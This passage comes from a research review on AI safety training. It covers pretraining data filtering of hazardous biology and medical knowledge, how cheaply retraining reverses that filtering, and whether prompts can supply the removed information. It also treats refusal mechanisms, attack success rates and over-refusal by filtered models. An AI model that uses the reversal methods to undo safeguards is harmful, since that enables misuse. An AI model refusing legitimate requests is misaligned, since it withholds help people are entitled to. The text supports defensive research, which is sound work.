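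The size of the gap also depends on the lens, and two reasonable lenses gave gaps that differed by a factor of nearly six in the 4-billion-weight model. In one training run per size, the team repeated the measurement with a simpler lens that skips the matrix Jₗ and treats each hidden state as if it were already the last one. The gap fell from 0.121 to 0.052 in the 4-billion-weight model and was indistinguishable from zero in the smallest model. When the team instead used a single matrix, fitted to the original model, for both copies, the gap at 4 billion weights rose to 0.302. This makes it unlikely that the result comes only from translating each copy differently.

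A human annotator checked the first judging pass by reviewing 700 pairs of prompts and words, and confirmed 107 of the 110 words that the judge had marked as concrete hazards. The audit didn't cover the roles, which matter more for interpreting the result. To refuse a request about deception, a model presumably has to recognize it as deception, and "phishing" could appear in its hidden states for that reason alone. The judge labeled the word a means of deception based only on the prompt and the word, without information about how the model was using it.

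Differences in the refusals may also account for part of the gap, because the team read each copy's hidden states while it produced its own answer. If exposed models tended to discuss the harm more in their refusals, related words would appear more often in their lists.

### What the exposure can and cannot represent

Yang and colleagues have good evidence that training history can leave a measurable trace in models even when their refusals match. When they gave both copies the same further harmful training, the exposed copies also became unsafe faster at first, though this difference later disappeared in the models with 4 billion weights. The trace seems to have some connection with behavior.

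The experiment is weaker evidence that pretraining leaves similar traces. Both copies had the same pretraining, so the experiment measured the effect of 1,000 harmful answers added afterward. Pretraining uses far more text, with harmful passages scattered through it, often inside news reports, novels or arguments against the harm. The harmful answers in the experiment were direct replies to requests, and training on them teaches a model to comply. The extra words in the lists may therefore reflect a greater tendency to comply more than new knowledge.

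A third copy, trained on 1,000 harmless answers before safety tuning, would show how much of the gap comes from extra training of any kind. The story experiment by Jain and colleagues used tiny models, but it is more relevant to the pretraining question because its control model was pretrained on different data. Later experiments that vary the amount of toxic text in pretraining are even more relevant.

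### "I do not know" and "I will not say"

A model can also refuse because it lacks the answer. If these refusals looked different inside the model from refusals on safety grounds, an auditor might be able to tell which kind a model was giving.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or otherwise unanswerable, and another made a similar request about a real but sensitive target. For instance, both might ask for a phone number. Each had a counterpart that the model should answer. The team used three chat models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) and a version of each further trained on both kinds of refusal.

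For each kind of refusal, the team used the matched prompts to calculate a direction at every layer, much as Park and colleagues did for categories of harm. The directions for ignorance and safety were similar. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models, in the early to middle layers.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their matched controls also classified 80 to 86% of the ignorance prompts and their controls correctly. But a probe trained on ignorance was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on a general signal to refuse, and ignorance refusals more on a separate judgment about whether the question has an answer.

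The reasons for refusing became distinct mainly in the last few layers. When Son and colleagues translated the final-layer directions into words, the shared part favored "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the directions linked safety with words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and ignorance with words such as "presently". Adding the part specific to one kind of refusal could also change the reason a model gave. The team describes this as a model first committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason.

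These results don't provide a test for hidden knowledge. A model whose pretraining data contained nothing about pension fraud could still recognize that a request involved cheating someone, and it would probably refuse on safety grounds. Its hidden states might look much like those of a model that knew how to run the scam. The study's ignorance prompts named fictional or unsupported things, so they don't cover a real hazard that one model knows about and another doesn't. The sets also include only clear cases, because the team kept a set only if all six models refused both prompts they should refuse and answered both controls. To find out whether the internal signal can reveal ignorance of a hazard, researchers would need to compare a model trained on the hazardous material with one trained without it.

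### Are the safe regions only local?

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, claiming to have proved that alignment creates only local "safety regions" while the knowledge from pretraining stays "globally connected" to harmful concepts. If that were true of every current alignment method, adding more safety data would never be enough, and developers would have to change the pretrained knowledge itself.

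Their argument starts from a general description of alignment. Training chooses weights θ that minimize

L_align(θ) + γR(θ)

The first term rewards safe and helpful behavior. The second, weighted by γ, penalizes the model for moving away from what it learned in pretraining.

The proof then divides all inputs into aligned ones, which are like those in the alignment data, and unaligned ones. By definition, the two groups don't overlap, so the alignment data cover only part of what the model saw in pretraining. This conclusion is true, but it comes straight from the definition, and few people would dispute it.

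Next, the paper argues that the training signal from L_align vanishes for unaligned inputs, so that safety tuning has no effect on them. The resulting model is supposed to give an answer y to an input x with probability

P_pre(y | x) · e^(A − γD) / Z for aligned inputs

P_pre(y | x) · e^(−γD) for unaligned inputs

P_pre is the pretrained model's probability, A is the effect of alignment, D is the penalty for departing from pretraining, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A, the safety term, is missing from the second line.

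The argument fails at that step because the proof lets the model's answers to unaligned inputs be set separately, as if those inputs had their own weights. A real model uses the same weights for every input, so training on some inputs also affects its answers to others. Similarly, refitting a straight line to points between 0 and 1 changes its height at 5, although there is no data point there. López-Ávila and colleagues observed this kind of generalization when they trained Qwen to refuse political manipulation. It gave far fewer unsafe answers on other subjects and also refused many harmless prompts.

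Safety tuning can generalize weakly, as Aziz and colleagues found for harmful requests in languages that are rare on the web. Such results support the idea that safety tuning becomes less reliable as inputs get further from its training examples, but not that its effect drops to zero at a boundary.

The mathematics has two other problems. The paper treats D as never negative, so the probabilities in the second line add up to less than 1 unless D is zero for every answer. If D is zero for every answer, the tuned model is identical to the pretrained one on unaligned inputs, which is what the proof needed to establish. Also, the formal statement about the vanishing signal gives a limit proportional to the square root of the share of *unaligned* inputs, but its proof uses the share of *aligned* inputs. Since the paper considers nearly all pretraining text unaligned, the limit as stated hardly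 shrinks.

Even the guarantee for aligned inputs depends on an incorrect step in its proof. The proof treats the average of e^(−X) as no larger than e^(−average of X), when it is at least as large. For example, if X is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the average of e^(−X) is about 0.57, and e^(−average of X) is about 0.37.

The paper's final result is a minimum level of risk for unaligned inputs:

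risk ≥ ½ · max(0, R_pre − γΔΩ)

R_pre is the risk from the pretrained model, Δ is a limit on how far tuning moved the weights, and Ω measures how sensitive the penalty D is to that movement. If R_pre is 0.4, the minimum risk is 0.15 when γΔΩ is 0.1, and zero when γΔΩ is 0.4 or more. Even if every earlier step were correct, the formula would allow a model to be completely safe on unaligned inputs if tuning had moved its weights far enough.

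The paper by Lian and colleagues contains no theorem about harmful concepts being "globally connected". Its geometric appendix discusses distance from the aligned inputs, not whether paths link harmless ideas to harmful ones. The paper also reports attacks that succeeded against most of the 23 models tested. Those results are evidence that the models could still produce harmful answers, but they can't show that every alignment method must leave that ability in place.

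Alignment data covers only some of the inputs a model can receive, so a model that behaves well on inputs like its training examples may not behave well on others.

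## Removing hazardous material before pretraining

Safety tuning teaches a model when to withhold hazardous knowledge. Pretraining filtering removes hazardous text from the corpus so that the model never learns from it. If the model lacks the knowledge, its failures to refuse matter much less.

Experiments published since 2025 have found that filtering can weaken a model's knowledge of a chosen field and leave its knowledge of most other fields nearly intact. Their results differ on how hard it is to restore the weakened knowledge.

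### The procedure

A filtering experiment has five steps.

1. Define the target. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about pension fraud has to decide whether a police warning about a scam counts.
2. Build a classifier that scores each document by how likely it is to contain the target material.
3. Set a threshold and remove every document that scores above it.
4. Train matched models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the original, with the same design and the same amount of text.
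5. Test both models on the target, on neighboring subjects that the filter may have damaged, and on unrelated skills.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure at Anthropic to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier, from a search for listed names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's larger models, to judge whether a document violated a written policy.

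They ranked most of the classifiers by F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model for the full scan. They tried the small model alone, with Sonnet as a second step, and with the list of names as an additional filter.

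They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. They then tested the models on WMDP for harmful knowledge and on chemistry and biology questions from MMLU for related knowledge. They also tested them on prose, code, mathematics and the rest of MMLU.

At the team's chosen threshold, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the share of the above-chance score that remained was

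(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Anthropic reports that filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing on WMDP by 33%, which is a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. The unfiltered model showed little hazardous knowledge to begin with, and some of the filtered model's remaining advantage may come from guessable questions rather than knowledge. Scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests. Stricter filtering thresholds mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology.

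### Why the best classifier did worse on real documents

Adding Sonnet as a second step stopped the filter from lowering WMDP scores. Models trained on the doubly checked corpus scored slightly higher than models trained with no filtering, although Sonnet had the highest F1 score.

The most likely cause is the test that produced the F1 scores. The team had no labeled documents, so they generated them. They had a helpful-only version of Sonnet answer WMDP questions to produce harmful documents, and had Sonnet answer MMLU science questions to produce harmless ones. The classifiers therefore had to distinguish chatbot answers about weapons from chatbot answers about ordinary science. Few documents in a web corpus are that clear-cut, since it contains news reports, histories, textbooks and long papers in which only one paragraph may be hazardous.

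Chen and colleagues suggest this mismatch as an explanation. They add that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas the fine-tuned model could learn the distinction from examples. The way they combined the classifiers may also have contributed. If Sonnet was used to confirm what the small model had flagged, any hazardous documents it wrongly cleared would have gone back into the corpus.

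The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found the material they meant to remove. This is a useful check on the filter's precision, but it can't show what the filter missed. Developers should test a filter on real documents from the corpus, including a sample of those it lets through.

### A two-stage filter for biology

O'Brien and colleagues, whose corrections to WMDP appeared earlier, ran a larger experiment on biology alone. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so they wanted to know whether a lack of hazardous knowledge would last longer under retraining than a trained refusal.

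O'Brien and colleagues filter documents in two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from 15,231 research papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus without further checks. This stage clears 91.58% of pretraining documents and takes very little computation. A small classifier then checks the rest. They trained it on research papers, on versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and on nearly 60,000 web documents that Llama had labeled, so that it could handle the variety of text on the web.

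The second stage matters because the word list is crude. On a test set that included web documents, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary medical research.

Of the team's two main filters, the "strong" one skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same in the main phase of pretraining but uses both the term list and the classifier in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. Using both throughout would have added 0.83% to the training compute.

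Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The table shows their scores. Random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

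The strongly filtered model did no better than chance on the cloze test. On the full multiple-choice test, which includes guessable questions, it scored 39.9%, against 52.8% for the unfiltered model. By Anthropic's formula, it kept 54% of its above-chance score, close to the two thirds in Anthropic's experiment. The model therefore seems to have lost about half of its knowledge by one test and all of it by the other. Chen and colleagues used only the multiple-choice version, so their filter may have worked better than their result suggests.

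### Resistance to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained their models on papers about the subjects the filter had targeted. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. In earlier studies, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if the models had never learned the material. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

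The retraining used 300 million tokens, which is a lot by the standards of the field but only about 1/1,800 of the tokens used in pretraining. The team acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good data is harder to obtain than compute, since the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

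The team also tried to teach the models false biology in the final phase of training. Claude rewrote the target papers with subtle errors in one version and absurd ones in another. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, and so better at guessing.

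### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone includes in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered the questions once without the relevant abstract in the prompt and once with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about one subject but not the general ability to read a scientific text and answer questions about it.

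This is a serious limit now that many assistants can search the web. The team points out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That argument seems too reassuring, because a model that can read dozens of papers and explain how they fit together may help a novice much more than a list of links would.

Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the answer was in the prompt, so circuit breaking complements filtering. But no defense the team tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

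The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents also discards useful text. A long article about public health may contain only two hazardous sentences, but a document-level filter has to keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the relevant tokens.

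The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the related subject they wanted the models to retain.

Labeling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so the team started with an existing sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that Goodfire used to search preference data, and found 600 of its features that correspond to medical ideas. They labeled a token medical if at least two of these features were strongly active, then extended the label to adjacent tokens with weaker medical activity. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" could therefore get a medical label, although "insert" alone wouldn't. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus.

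The simpler way to use the labels is loss masking. The model reads the flagged tokens but never learns to predict them:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for every other token. The stricter method, removal, also replaces each flagged token with a blank, so the model can't pick up its meaning from context. Removal leaves gaps in the text, but it worked better.

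Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. They took a filtered model's prediction loss on medical text and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computing used by the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extending a trend line, because it exceeds the range of compute used in the experiment. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the size, so the largest model used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. Token removal's advantage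 over document filtering is still large, and it appeared at every model size.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. The model trained with token removal answered consumers' health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One reply began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change.

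When the team flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but then the model also learns everything else more slowly.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model with no knowledge of a hazardous subject might not recognize requests about it, and so might not learn to refuse them. This worry has some basis, because models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text can be worse at identifying toxicity.

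Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer general requests from Alpaca, then tested them on held-out prompts of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

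Their explanation is that token removal makes the task easy, because the model only has to separate words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. Toxicity is harder because insults use ordinary words that also appear in many other contexts in the training data.

But when the team trained probes on the hidden states to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, the probes did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. A filtered model may therefore learn to refuse an entire removed subject but struggle to answer harmless questions about it. The paired prompts that López-Ávila and colleagues used to teach a precise boundary might not work well on such a model.

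So a model that lacks hazardous knowledge can still learn to refuse, at least when the developer removes tokens and accepts refusal of the whole subject. Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. removed documents and did not run this test, but the poor result for document filtering suggests that someone should run it.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Filtering is already the usual safeguard for AI models trained on biological sequences, whose developers often release the weights. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

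In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well data filtering works. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids in the chain, much as a text model predicts missing words.

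The team used four filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries in the corpus. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%.

In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data made predictions about mutations in viral proteins less accurate but hardly changed predictions for non-viral proteins. For viral proteins, the rank correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.124 on average across 31 sets of measurements. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in text models, as did Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), with models of up to 5 billion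 weights.

The filter's effect varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's total loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident of any decline on mutations. The family that includes influenza showed almost none. Reporting only the average would give a false impression of what the filter protects against, just as an average refusal rate can hide a kind of harmful request that a model often fails to refuse.

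The filter's effect was also cheap to reverse. Further training on the removed proteins brought the largest model back to the unfiltered model's level for $47 to $79 of computing. The cost was lower for smaller models, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Their cost estimate leaves out finding and preparing the data, which costs little for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

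### Why the studies disagree about durability

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as highly resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it isn't durable. Much of the disagreement arises because they judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with other safeguards and found that it lasted more than ten times as long. Maiwald and colleagues looked at the price of undoing it, and estimate that one of the retraining runs in the earlier study cost about $50 and that someone who already had suitable data could reverse that filter for less than $100. The second estimate assumes that a run of that length restores the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted it. Even so, 10,000 steps of retraining need not be expensive.

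Data availability is a bigger difference. Public databases list viral proteins by species, so anyone who wants to reverse a protein filter can download what it removed, but hazardous technical text is scattered and takes expertise to select. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering in open biological models as slowing or deterring misuse without blocking it, since anyone can retrain an open model on public data. For the same reason, Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most sensitive data. In their experiments, a model that hadn't trained on a viral family generally didn't become good at it by training on other families.

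Protein models and text models may also differ in how much they can infer. In the protein study, further training only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations. Training filtered text models on Wikipedia produced no comparable recovery of biology knowledge. Proteins from very different organisms follow the same physical rules, but a particular laboratory finding is hard to infer from an encyclopedia. The comparison is loose, though, because the laboratory measurements were much closer to the missing subject than Wikipedia was.

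The definition of recovery can matter even more. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also targeted medicine, using models of up to about 1 billion weights. It measured recovery by how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. With document filtering, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 1/200,000 of its pretraining tokens. Token filtering about doubled that amount.

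These numbers, which make filtering look almost worthless, come from a test that is easy to pass. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, with no extra training on medical papers. A filtered model could probably match it largely by learning how such papers are written, long before it had learned as much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of facts, which takes longer to learn. Factual knowledge is the better measure of misuse risk, although a written test of it doesn't come close to measuring what a person could do with the model's help.

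To make the filter last longer, Glarou and Jaggi mainly propose adding active suppression, which applies gradient ascent to some of the removed documents at regular intervals during pretraining. The largest model then needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did with filtering alone. General performance barely suffered, and the advantage grew with model size. Gradient ascent is fragile when developers apply it after pretraining, so the timing seems to matter. They haven't tested the method on hazardous knowledge or on large models. On medical question sets, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest retraining runs.

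### The cost to legitimate science

Scientists who work in the filtered field are the most likely to miss the removed knowledge. A model that predicts viral mutations badly is less useful to someone who designs vaccines, and a chatbot that knows little virology is a poor assistant in a virology laboratory. Tests of general ability don't show this loss, because the missing knowledge is what the filter was supposed to remove.

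Filtering can also weaken a model's knowledge of neighboring fields. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering made correct answers to biology questions less probable, with an effect about a third as large as that on medicine. Other subjects were nearly unaffected. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus, far more than O'Brien and colleagues did. The smaller cut did little measurable harm, perhaps partly because O'Brien's team replaced some of the removed text with biology documents that the classifier had approved.

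A narrow filter keeps more science in the training data but also leaves in more hazardous knowledge. No classifier can fully avoid this tradeoff, because some facts are needed to make both vaccines and weapons. How narrow the filter should be also depends on who will have the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and verify users, so it may reasonably keep knowledge that would be reckless to include in an open-weight release.

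A developer could ease the conflict by training two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in pretraining, so the developer could teach the removed material to a finished model at moderate cost and offer that version only to vetted researchers.

Roland and colleagues propose a method that needs only one model. They add small modules to each layer and assign one set to each sensitive field, such as virology or cybersecurity. When the model reads a virology paper, the training procedure always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The developer can then switch those modules off for ordinary users and leave them on for virologists. In tests with four specialist fields, switching off a field's modules had nearly the same effect as filtering out that field's data, and the method needed one training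 run instead of five.

When the developer had labeled only some of the specialist documents, the modular method removed the knowledge far better than filtering did. A filter leaves every unlabeled document in the corpus for the model to learn from.

The separation is imperfect because some specialist knowledge still reaches the shared part of the model. Roland and colleagues tested its resistance to retraining with only a small amount of specialist text, and they expect that more text would restore some of the ability. Anyone who publishes the weights would also have to delete the sensitive modules first, so scientists who rely on open models would still lack them.

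## Keeping harmful material and teaching the model about it

Filtering withholds knowledge from a model, which is a weak defense against harms that take no special knowledge. For example, to decline a request for a racist joke, a model has to recognize that the joke is racist, and this may require knowing a coded phrase or an old stereotype. If a filter removed every page that used or discussed the phrase, the model might well write the joke.

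Some researchers therefore keep harmful text in the corpus, or rewrite it, so that the model learns to recognize harm. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. It also builds on Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. Li, Chen and colleagues reason that if later training can't remove a model's grasp of toxicity, developers could try strengthening that grasp during pretraining, which would give later training a clearer target.

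### Overlapping concepts

Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in a model's hidden states, as Park and colleagues did for categories of harm. A model handles far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlapped with the one for slang, pushing a model away from toxic text would also change how it used slang. Li and colleagues suspected that concepts rare in the training data overlap more with others, which would make them harder to change without affecting those other concepts.

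They call this overlap entanglement and define it for each feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j

Each v is a vector of length one. A feature scores 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if another feature lies along the same line. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones. With three features in two dimensions, the most even arrangement sets the three lines 60 degrees apart, and every feature scores 0.5. Moving one line further from the other two lowers its score but brings those two closer together.

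For N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

The team tested its idea on a tiny model with four-dimensional hidden states. The training data came from three artificial generators, each of which cycled through four symbols in its own pattern. Each combination of generator and symbol counted as a feature, which gives 12 features in 4 dimensions and a lower bound of √(8/44), or about 0.43. This bound applies to the largest of the 12 values, but the paper treats it as a minimum for their average.

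When one generator supplied little of the data, its features overlapped more with the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the average for the other features, about 0.8. The tiny model was therefore far from using its space evenly, and the bound explains little of the result. The fall itself is the evidence for the team's idea, and it was measured in a model with far fewer dimensions than a real one.

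### Training on forum abuse

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on mixtures of two public datasets. C4 is web text with most of the toxic material already filtered out, and the other dataset comes from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps until the posts made up 25% of the data. The totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each mixture. They chose 25% as an exaggeration and don't recommend it.

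Models trained on more 4chan data were better at identifying toxic statements, though the difference inside the models was modest. The team trained linear probes on the attention heads, which move information between tokens, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more heads reached high accuracy. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores between 31.2% and 32.8% for every mixture after the same number of training tokens.

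The team then steered each model by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. They tested three steering strengths and used an automated tool to rate the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. Steering also damages general ability, which the team measured by the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text. Because a given strength damaged some models more than others, the table compares results at similar losses.

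| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it did much better on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, with a toxicity score of 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, against 28.31 at 2.72 for the clean model. Those two settings gave almost the same toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, and the last two rows of the table are close as well. The paper's main result therefore depends a good deal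 on which test is used. The team had trained its probes on ToxiGen statements, which may have made steering more effective on that test.

The benefit also varied with the kind of later training. The next table shows toxicity on ToxiGen after supervised tuning and after DPO, both with general-purpose data.

| Share of 4chan data | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 |
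| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 |

As the share of 4chan data rose to 15%, toxicity fell by 12 points under DPO, with little change in prediction loss, and by less than 2 points under supervised tuning. DPO learns from rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so it may make more use of a clear internal distinction between toxic and harmless text. At 20%, toxicity rose again under both methods, and with steering it began to rise after 10%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best amount by experiment.

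The experiment supports leaving some abusive text in pretraining data, but it doesn't show that developers should add 4chan posts to an ordinary web corpus. C4 is unusually clean, and most corpora already contain plenty of abuse.

A developer who cares mainly about the base model's own output might still prefer to clean the corpus. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic text before training. Models trained on the rewritten corpus were much less toxic and did about as well on other tasks, though rewriting can flatten sarcasm and strong emotion. In the first two rows of the steering table, the clean model was also less toxic before anyone intervened, so the dispute is about which model responds better to later training.

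*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the model reads toxic passages during pretraining, but the training loss gives it no incentive to produce the toxic tokens. The model still has to predict the harmless text that follows them, which is easier if it has learned what the toxic part means. The method improved recognition of toxic content without making the model's own output more toxic. Rathi and Radford used a similar technique, loss masking, to suppress medical knowledge, and it worked less well than removing the tokens. A model can still learn from masked tokens it reads as context, which is a drawback when the goal is to remove knowledge but is what Wang, Finlayson and colleagues intended.

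### What each part of safety pretraining added

Maini and colleagues made several changes to the corpus for their safety-pretrained model, which mostly kept its refusals after training on school mathematics. They added the changes one at a time to see which ones mattered. The table shows each version's attack success rate after safety tuning and then the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
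|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (harm score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tags | About 8% |

A Llama model rewrote the pages with harm scores of 1 to 3 in a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and added context about why the subject is sensitive. For example, it turned the catalog entry for the Duluth lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

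For the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations so that the model would not learn to refuse in only one format. To make the moral education data, they rewrote the same dialogues as articles like those on educational websites.

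The team inserted a special marker, called a harm tag, at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. The model learns to predict the tag wherever text is harmful, so the tag's probability can be used to detect harmful text. As the model generates text, the team's SafeBeam method keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without SafeBeam, so an open release may lose some of the protection.

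The tags worked much better in pretraining than in later tuning. When the team pretrained a model on ordinary text and added the tags only to the tuning data, attacks on the model succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training.

These changes did not noticeably reduce general ability. Average scores on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for all the versions the team compared. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but its results section reports no apparent loss on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

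### Why the safest text gave a less safe model

Later papers cite the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% as evidence that models need exposure to harmful text. Maini and colleagues also attribute the rise to a model not learning how to respond to unsafe patterns it never saw. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of exposure.

The model trained on the safest pages was given harmful requests during safety tuning and learned to refuse them. Lack of exposure during pretraining would therefore have to explain why refusals learned after pretraining weakened more easily, which is a more complicated claim.

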